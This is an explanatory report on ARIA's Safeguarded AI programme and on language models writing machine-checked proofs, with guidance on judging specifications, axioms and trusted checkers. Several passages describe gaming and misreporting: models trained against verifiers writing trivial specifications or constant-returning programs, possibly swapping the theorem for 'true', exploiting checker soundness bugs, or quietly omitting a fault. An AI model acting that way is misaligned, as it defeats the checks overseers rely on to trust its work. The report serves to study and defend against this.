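ARIA began with theory. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, with Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety among the closed ones. Together, the teams were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling and specification languages. In early 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces.

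Some of the theorists have worked on certificates for systems with many parts. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the active projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable by giving each state a number that falls as the system settles. Combining these functions could let engineers certify each part of a grid under stated assumptions about its neighbours, instead of analysing the whole grid at once.

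The clearest measured result connected with a theory team comes from the method for checking chip designs described earlier, which solved more problems than the leading commercial tool. Mirco Giacobbe, who co-invented it, leads an active ARIA project on supermartingale certificates. Because the method dates from 2024, the programme's first year, it is better evidence for the general approach than for the effect of ARIA's funding.

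Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One, from the start-up HASH, studied how drug companies get medicines to patients. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses. This was useful groundwork, and Dalrymple had planned in his thesis for teams to study their users' needs before the tools were ready. But a supply-chain model is only the first of the three parts a safety guarantee requires.

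### Cancelling the machine-learning phase

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning money, £18 million according to the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, to a single non-profit organisation. In the thesis, Dalrymple wanted the organisation to work under tight security, because the same techniques could help people misuse AI. In a first phase, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

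ARIA stopped the competition in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. Tests by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

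Shortly before the application deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered this, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

His argument is stronger for the cancelled work on drafting world models and finding proofs, which models should do better as they improve at code and mathematics. It is weaker for the team's plan to develop a way to train neural controllers that a verifier can handle. Better language models do not make a grid controller easier to verify, although they could help researchers find out how to train one that is.

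Dalrymple wanted instead to broaden the tools and release them openly, so that AI companies could use them to train their next models. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn tricks that work only on those tests, but if it has to supply a proof, the proof must cover every case. Each generation of models trained with the tools would then make better use of them.

ARIA changed the applications next, dropping a planned second round on physical systems in early 2026 but letting the existing projects finish. The original goal was to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had thought developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, but wrote that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. If people can use such models directly, a gatekeeper restrains only systems whose operators choose to install one.

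### A second thesis with a different aim

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, replaced him as director. In her thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moves the £18 million to the tools and judges that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to form in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

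The second plan shifts the proofs' main purpose from restraining the most powerful AI systems to protecting software and infrastructure from attacks, including attacks by unrestrained AI systems. The two aims overlap, since Dalrymple also wanted verified systems to defend people against rogue AI, and some of the newer work is about containing AI agents. But the second plan can do some good even without any AI company's agreement.

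The tools also changed. Ammann argues that existing proof software suits people editing text files, and wants a database that many AI agents can use at once. For example, one agent might prove that a grid will survive the loss of any single power line, and another might then lower the capacity of one line in the model. The database would recheck only what depends on that line and, if the proof no longer worked, report which condition failed.

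Agents would write most of the proofs, so people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore also wants software that shows reviewers unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and that checks whether new observations still fit the world model once a system is running.

### Starting with cybersecurity

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for proofs about security software. It covers "pure cyber", ARIA's term for attacks that consist only of sending data to code running on hardware. Such an attack succeeds only if an input makes the code do something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify what the code may do and prove that it never does anything else, no such input exists.

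This choice avoids much of Andrew Dickson's objection to guaranteed safe AI, because a program is far easier to describe than a human body or a city. The world model is still a problem, though, because manufacturers usually describe what a processor's instructions do in hundreds of pages of prose, some of it ambiguous. The call also excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's products. ARIA estimates that the remaining "pure cyber" attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the damage.

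A good precedent for the programme is the verified flight-control software that DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded from 2012 to 2017. Expert attackers could not break the software, some of which was for a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, is now ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle to wider use was the amount of labour verification required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

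ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make proof-based verification practical on a large scale. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter published in SoTA Letters, Ammann argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone attacks.

The call planned for three to six "Blue Teams", with about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent "Red Team" to attack their work. They follow an eight-week cycle:

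- For six weeks, each Blue Team builds and verifies a component against a stated specification and a list of the attacks it should withstand.
- For one week, the Red Team tries to break it. The attackers have been able to watch the development and verification throughout.
- In the last week, the Blue Team studies the attackers' report and chooses its next target with ARIA.

The attackers are there because the components could be insecure even if the proofs are correct, for instance if a specification omits a real line of attack. ARIA expected teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle on average for computing. A project that runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for about eight cycles, so computing could cost £1.6 million, around half of a typical award.

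By mid-October 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects to share £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open, with new proposals reviewed every quarter, but the whole programme is due to end in late 2027. A team that started on 1 September 2026 would have completed only one cycle by early December, too little to judge whether the method works at scale.

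### What the original plan has not yet tested

ARIA changed the programme before any gatekeeper reached a trial, so the changes provide little evidence about whether the 2024 plan would have worked. All three doubts that Dalrymple set out to answer remain.

The tools that would let ordinary experts specify safety are still being built. The main test of whether a certified controller can outperform uncertified ones did not go ahead, because the team that would have trained the controller never received the funding. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, with engineers certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. Dalrymple's figures of 15 years and 5% were assumptions about what would make an agreement stable, and nobody has shown that the safer route can meet them.

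The cybersecurity projects may provide evidence about adoption, since ARIA chose teams partly for their ability to get their work into use. Success would be encouraging but would not settle the original question, because a company that chooses a certified AI controller may have to give up a more capable one, while a water company that installs a verified firewall gives up little.

Ammann acknowledges that the benefit her plan gets from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". A proof checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, so agents that only search for proofs need little trust. But agents will also help people write models and specifications, and no checker can verify that these describe the right thing. She leaves open whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

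As a precaution, Dalrymple's design allowed only AI systems of roughly human ability to propose changes to the models and specifications, while the systems that searched for proofs or did the final job could be far more capable. The second thesis does not repeat this limit. Without the machine-learning phase, the programme also depends more on whatever models AI companies release. People will still review the specifications, but an agent could omit one rare fault from a long list, by mistake or on purpose, and reviewers trying to keep up with a fleet of agents might not notice.

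## Getting language models to write proofs

ARIA's second plan relies on AI agents to write most of its proofs. Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, but a proof checker makes most of these mistakes harmless. If a model proposes a hundred wrong proofs and the checker rejects them all, the only loss is time. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best applications for language models.

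### The loop on a ten-line program

1. Someone states the theorem in a formal language.
2. The model proposes a proof, or a smaller statement that would help to prove it.
3. The checker runs.
4. If the checker reports an error, the model reads it and tries again.

As an example, here is the water tank's filter in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. To keep the program short, an open valve always adds exactly 8 litres, and all amounts are whole numbers.

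```
method Run(start: int, errors: seq<int>) returns (level: int)
  requires start <= 100
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |errors| ==> -2 <= errors[i] <= 2
  ensures level <= 100
{
  level := start;
  for i := 0 to |errors| {
    if level + errors[i] <= 90 { level := level + 8; }
  }
}
```

The list `errors` holds the sensor's error in each minute. The two `requires` lines are assumptions, and the `ensures` line is the theorem. The list can have any length, so the theorem applies however long the tank is in use.

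On the first run, Dafny reports that it cannot prove the `ensures` line. It analyses a loop using only the loop's invariants, which are conditions stated to hold before every pass, and this loop has none. Suppose the model adds `invariant level <= 92`, because the filter never opens the valve above that level. Dafny rejects this, since the tank may start at 100. Given the error message, the model changes the line to `invariant level <= 100`, which is the idea behind the designers' proof by induction. Dafny then does the arithmetic and accepts the program.

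Most programmers have never learned to write such annotations. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that adds them automatically, using a language model and a search procedure. The model has to break a harder theorem into lemmas and run the loop on each.

The model must not be able to edit the theorem. Otherwise it could replace `level <= 100` with `true` and pass at once.

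### Learning from the checker

Developers can also use the loop to train a model by reinforcement learning, which requires an automatic way to recognise success. For ordinary code they usually run tests, but a faulty program can pass them and be rewarded.

Suppose a model writes 91 instead of 90 in the filter. A tester who starts the tank at 0, 50 and 100 litres will never see it overflow, whatever errors the sensor makes. But a tank that starts at 5 litres can reach 93. If the sensor then reads 2 litres too low, the valve opens and the level goes to 101. The faulty program would earn the full reward from these tests but nothing from a sound verifier, because the theorem is now false and no invariant can prove it.

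A model that never finds a proof never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore need theorems of varying difficulty. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems stated in Lean, and in July 2024 the system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

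The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. Its training divided hard theorems into smaller parts to make them easier to learn from. A large model sketched a proof in Lean and left gaps, and a much smaller model tried to fill each gap. DeepSeek trained the prover on the completed proofs, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each proof that Lean accepted. The resulting model solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition. Aleph, a later prover from the company Logical Intelligence, solves 99.4% of the benchmark.

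However, high scores can be misleading. Levine gives the example of a prover that has a high pass rate on a benchmark full of short template problems, but whose user is a mathematician who needs to prove one difficult lemma.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test of long proofs. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard launched a project to put a proof into Lean, which was expected to take years. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had put a proof into Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main Lean library it builds on.

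Dozens of agents worked on the project in parallel. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent could pick an unproved statement from the graph and work on it without remembering the rest of the project. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so other agents could find and reuse it. Humans guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to prove soon.

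The agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 460 for every line of the finished proof. A line contains far fewer than that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning and discarded attempts. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

This was a new check of a known result, but language models also write checked proofs of new mathematics. For example, agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about DupocBot and CupodBot. Anthropic says that it has formalised many of Claude's recent discoveries while Claude was still working on the proofs, and that Claude seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations.

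Checking a proof can take more work than finding it. In August 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic puts the model's output at 31 million tokens, about 1/200 of what the agents needed to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The two results differ greatly in size, but the comparison suggests why researchers may publish a new argument before anyone has formalised it.

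### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Language models were at first less successful at proofs about programs. VERINA, a benchmark from 2025, contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model tested when the benchmark launched, o4-mini, produced a successful proof for only 3.6% of them with one attempt at each.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs.

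Nobody had written a formal specification for most of this software. The researchers got round this by starting from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs for this purpose. For a library such as libexpat, which reads XML files, the method works like this:

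1. A compiler turns the library and one of its test programs into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple set of instructions.
2. The test becomes a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq checks it.
4. If a bug makes the theorem false, Claude repairs the code and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

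Fuzzing could not try every input under 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 test programs, about two per library. The proofs cover only the code that those programs can reach. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe.

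Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. A Russian-language news report, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, lists several. In one decompression program, a counter could fall below zero. Computers often store counters in a form without negative numbers, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives the largest possible value. The program could then write outside the memory reserved for it, which attackers can sometimes exploit. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory, whereas fuzzers mostly try small inputs. Others included a security flaw in libexpat and a logical error that let users bypass a download limit.

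According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to zlib's published standard. This is stronger than proving that the code never crashes, because a decompressor can return wrong output without crashing.

### What the proofs cost

The standard comparison is seL4, the operating system kernel that people verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. ARIA's figures, given earlier, are somewhat higher.

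EconoTimes reports that the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. Anthropic's article has 15 authors. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for six weeks, that would be 90 person-weeks, or less than two person-years. This estimate leaves out the cost of running Claude and any earlier work on the tools.

| Project | What the proofs establish | Lines of proof | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
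| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification says. | 200,000 | People |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs do not crash on inputs under 64 MB. | 180 million | Claude |
| Signal's library | The code provides the protocol's main security guarantees. | 6.5 million | AI agents |

The seL4 proof is still not directly comparable. It establishes that the kernel does everything it should, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. Claude's proofs are also far longer for what they prove. The seL4 project needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. OpenNET gives 600,000 lines as typical for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines for each machine instruction, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. Nobody is likely to read such a proof, so people have to trust Rocq and the statement of the theorem.

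Another project reduced human labour just as sharply in translating between proof assistants. The company Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq into Lean, and to verify the translation. People spent about two days on it, and the company estimates it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind paper in the third row of the table, used AI agents to verify the library behind the messaging app Signal. The theorems concern security properties, such as whether messages stay secret and whether users can tell who sent them. The proofs apply to unmodified machine code for AArch64, the processor type in most phones. One agent drafted the specifications with human guidance, and others searched for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean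 checks it against the approved specification, so an agent cannot get a proof accepted by changing the theorem.

### What cheaper proofs change for AI safety

Andrew Dickson objected that nobody had produced the proofs that provably safe infrastructure would need. The projects on Signal and the 123 libraries weaken this objection for software, but not for DNA synthesisers and drones, where the difficulty lies outside the code.

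Investors and public figures have become more interested too. The start-up &Truth raised $70 million in October 2026 to automate software verification (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). The company said some of its backers were leaders in AI safety but did not name them. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) call for mathematical verification to become a national mission. Most of this interest is in protecting software from attack. That helps AI safety if AI systems are among the attackers, or if the software confines an AI agent, but it does not make the agent itself safer.

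Someone also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. The 123 libraries needed much less of this work because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program.

In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check whether the description was right, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in roughly 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases. Only testing could have found these differences, because no one has fully described the standard interpreter mathematically.

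The world model also limits what the proofs cover. The RISC-V theorems assume that the program runs as a single thread and loads no outside code while it runs, and that the hardware behaves as the model predicts. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies involved believe is the first published proof about the complete run of an ordinary x86 program on Linux. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

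These numbers are manageable because engineers design processors to follow rules. A hospital floor is not designed that way, so better proof search would not correct the delivery robot's world model.

Large neural networks are still too hard to verify, for a different reason. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A verifier can easily handle either case for one unit, but the cases for 100 units can combine in up to 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. This is enough for small networks such as the racing car's, but not for a large language model, which has millions of units.

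Better proof search would help verify a neural network only if a manageable proof exists. Programmers usually have reasons to believe their code works, and a proof can follow those reasons. But training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, and there may be no short explanation of why the network behaves safely. For now, AI provers help more with verifying the code a model writes than with verifying the model itself.

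### Using models for tiling research

In an online exchange about tiling, Abram Demski wrote that AI models could help with the theory of trust between agents if they were "less liable to confabulate fake proofs". He considered the models of the time worse than useless for this work because they produced good-looking answers instead of correct ones.

The closest evidence since then comes from the Lean work on open-source games, which, like tiling, depend on Löb's theorem. AI agents wrote much of that code, so models can produce correct proofs in this area when a checker rejects the false ones. This doesn't show that they produce fewer false proofs when nobody checks. A researcher who asks a model for an informal argument about tiling still has to read it sceptically or have it formalised, though formalising it now takes much less work.

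Some open problems are already precise enough for this method. For example, Levine asks how large the proof budgets of two programs like DupocBot must be before they cooperate. As a first step, Levine suggests running the search for two actual programs in a weak formal system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

Tiling also needs new concepts. Demski's correspondent expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but was much more pessimistic about it finding good ways to formalise ideas. Demski replied that both kinds of work mattered, and that proving new theorems involves inventing concepts. Payor's result about the bot and its chocolate supports Demski. No prover could have got past the Löbian obstacle under the first definition of a good successor, but once Payor changed the definition, any proof assistant could have checked the remaining step in one line.

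## Judging what a machine-checked proof establishes

Anyone who wants to rely on a checked proof, such as one of Claude's proofs about the 123 software libraries, still has four questions to answer:

1. Does the theorem say what its users meant?
2. Which axioms and unfinished steps does the proof use?
3. What else has to work correctly, such as the checker, the compiler and the hardware?
4. Does the proof concern the program that is actually running?

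It makes sense to start with the theorem, because if it is the wrong one, the other answers hardly matter.

### Reading the theorem

This Dafny program is supposed to sort a list of numbers. Its `ensures` line requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one.

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
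{
  output := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts the program, although it returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so the theorem is true. The specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and some obvious repairs are still too weak:

| What the specification requires | A wrong answer it allows for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|
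| The output is in order | [] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also uses only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| It is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None |

In Dafny, the line `ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)` adds the missing condition.

Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain no repeats and only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the two lists share elements.

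The assumptions need the same attention as the conclusion. If a theorem assumes that x is both below zero and above zero, no number satisfies the assumption, so any conclusion follows. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports errors in the specifications of a C library that Amazon had verified, some of which had lasted for years. A check for theorems that hold only vacuously, like the one about x, found some of these errors. Measuring which lines of code the verification covered was not enough. In one case, the specification's simplified stand-in for a function hid an error.

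A badly written theorem can also be false. The AI proof-writing system described in *Maestro* (2026) proved that 22 statements in Lean benchmarks were false. Most were false because someone had translated the mathematics wrongly. One problem asked for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is an infinite sum. The Lean version used `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Here f(1) has no finite value, and Lean assigns such sums the value 0, so the statement to be proved was that 0 is irrational. This kind of mistake is less dangerous because a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement.

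### How often AI-written specifications are too weak

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval meant for code by Claude Opus 4.7. They reproduced an earlier method in which the model writes a program in Dafny, which Dafny's compiler then translates into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs from ten attempts at each of 164 short programming tasks. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` line, which states a condition the result must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification.

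About 93% of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so most of the programs were correct. The proofs contributed little to this, because without an `ensures` line, Dafny checks some general properties, such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answer is right. The method's prompt included an example with no `ensures` line, which encouraged the model to omit it.

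Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any proof that does not refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. A specification can also be too weak even when the program is correct. Of the 1,316 programs on the second set that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 also passed further checks on whether their specifications matched the task.

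People found similar problems by reading specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects tasks in which models must write verified programs. Researchers inspected a small sample of the successes by hand, and the paper reports that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

Training a model against a checker can make the problem worse, because the model is rewarded for satisfying the theorem as written. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes two ways this happened, both with programs that the verifier correctly accepted. The model wrote a program that always returned the same value when the specification was trivial, and it called a helper function when the task included one that already computed the answer.

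If the model also writes the specification, it can write a trivial one, such as `ensures true`, which can earn more reward than a useful specification whose proof fails. The training method in *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives such specifications no reward. In practice, subtler weaknesses may be more common. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a model trained by reinforcement learning on Dafny. In 52.2% of them the specification was weaker than the reference version, in 44.3% the verifier could not prove it, and in only 3.5% was it trivial. These percentages do not show how often the model failed overall.

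### Testing a specification

A good specification accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and designers can test both before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes a method that starts from known inputs and outputs. The sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] as the answer for [3, 1, 2]. The tester then changes the answer to something wrong, such as [] or [1, 1, 1], and checks that the specification rejects it. Researchers used this method to find the fault in the specification for common elements. In the same evaluation, they also found three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

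Dafny can run a version of this test. When one program calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the called program's specification. Suppose a test calls `Sort` on [3, 1, 2] and asserts that the result is [1, 2, 3]. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, Dafny cannot prove the assertion. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such tests consistently exposed weak specifications, including some for programs that had passed verification. Guided by the tests, two language models together produced working annotations for 98.2% of 110 programs.

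Another method changes the program instead of the answer. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a proof about a program called SimpleMultiSig. It reports running the prover on 32 deliberately faulty versions of the program to make sure that it failed on each. This also tests the prover, since a broken one might accept everything. Both methods catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to try.

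A more basic limit is that automatic checks can't detect an error when recognizing it requires knowing what people meant to formalize. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) put deliberate errors into formal models of games and into proofs about them. Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were only vacuously true. Neither check detected when a model had the wrong rules for the intended game or a theorem concerned the wrong goal.

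Asking an AI system to review its own theorems may not help much either. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean project on statistics in which three misstated theorems survived repeated rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposing larger and larger changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples to the theorems. The paper recommends rereading a theorem when its proof stays unfinished.

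### Asking users what they meant

Only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. These can be a few test cases or a full theorem for a verifier. This translation is difficult because ordinary requests are often ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

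A tool called TiCoder looks for such ambiguities by having a language model write several candidate programs and finding inputs on which they disagree. The user then sees an input with a possible output and says whether the output is right. Each answer rules out some candidates.

Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The study was small, used short benchmark tasks, and had people judge programs, which is easier than judging a long theorem. Still, most people can answer a question about one concrete list more reliably than they can read a formula with nested conditions.

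### Looking for axioms and gaps

Once the theorem is right, the next step is to check what the proof assumes. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare a new axiom. In Dafny, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. These are useful while a proof is unfinished, but a single false assumption can be enough to prove anything.

Some extra axioms are legitimate. Fallenstein and Kumar openly assumed the existence of very large infinite sets in their software for trusting updates. A reader needs a complete list of such assumptions, and Lean has a command that prints one. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that this command is part of the user interface and may have bugs. He proposed a separate tool that would also compare the proved theorem with a trusted copy, so that an untrusted prover could not substitute an easier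 theorem.

Li and colleagues took similar precautions with their self-modifying proof agent. Their fixed checking program ignores what the agent reports about its own success. It attaches the proof the agent returns to the original theorem and runs Lean again. It rejects `sorry` and any command that could introduce a different theorem, and runs the agent's code in a separate process so that the agent cannot interfere with the checking.

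### How far to trust the checker

Lean's *kernel* is the small core program that checks every finished proof. If it has a *soundness bug*, it may accept a proof of a false statement.

In July 2026, a forged Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was published. The forgery was by Ramana Kumar, who had built the HOL4 software with Fallenstein. The conjecture, which is still open, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof, and that its list of axioms was empty.

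Lean's developers released a fix within three days. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda, a second checker, had a different bug from the kernel's. Nanoda's developers had only just fixed it, and the forged proof exploited both bugs. A second checker therefore makes forgery harder but not impossible.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a falsehood, which an OpenAI researcher has since found using the company's internal models. Two were bugs in the kernel and one was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. Nanoda rejected the forged proofs based on one kernel bug but accepted the one based on the other. The runtime bug did not affect checkers built without Lean's runtime, so it helps if the second checker shares as little code as possible with the first. The release also blocks older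 versions of a common arithmetic library, because their bugs could make Lean accept wrong results.

All three bugs required a deliberately constructed, unusual input, so they are unlikely to have spoiled proofs written in good faith. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a model that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs" and expects more such cases.

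A proof checker can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, whose executable code did not match its mathematical definition.

### Where verified systems fail

The trusted base also includes the compiler, the hardware and any code that the proofs leave out. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, shows why this can matter. In 2011, researchers reported 325 bugs that they had found in various C compilers by testing them on random programs. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) recount in *The HACMS program* that the bugs in CompCert were in an unverified early stage and in its description of the hardware. The testers used six years of computing time and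 found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, though they found some in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), found the same pattern: none of CompCert's known bugs were in its verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor's instructions.

AI-written verified code has had similar results. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a file compression program in Lean. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems and gave the code to Claude to attack, without telling it that the program was verified. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also crashed lean-zip's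 archive reader, which nobody had verified, with a tiny file whose stated data size was enormous.

These results are good evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover, but proofs do not protect against a bad specification. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) cites a 2017 study that found more than a dozen bugs in three verified systems for coordinating several computers, and locates those bugs in the systems' formal specifications and proofs.

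### Matching the proof to the running program

A correct proof about source code may not apply to the program that a computer runs. The compiler may have changed the program's behaviour, or engineers may have edited the code since the proof. A user may also have chosen an unverified option. For example, lean-zip could use an ordinary C library in place of its verified code, and its theorems don't cover that library.

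Users don't have to trust the compiler if the theorem is about the compiled program, as it was when Anthropic verified the 123 libraries. The seL4 team achieved the same result by proving that their compiled kernel behaves as its C code does.

If the proof concerns only a design, engineers can compare the design with what the system does. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how Microsoft's engineers did this for a system that keeps records consistent across several computers. They recorded the system's actions and checked whether the verified design allowed each one. They found bugs in the code that verifying the design could not have revealed, as well as errors in the design that were not in the code. This method takes much less work than a proof about the code, but it covers only the runs that the engineers recorded.

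### What DARPA's attack teams found

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the verified flight software project that ARIA took as a model, tested all four steps at once by having professional attackers try to break into finished vehicles. The attackers had the source code and design documents but no physical access. Before the verification work began, they had six weeks to examine the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

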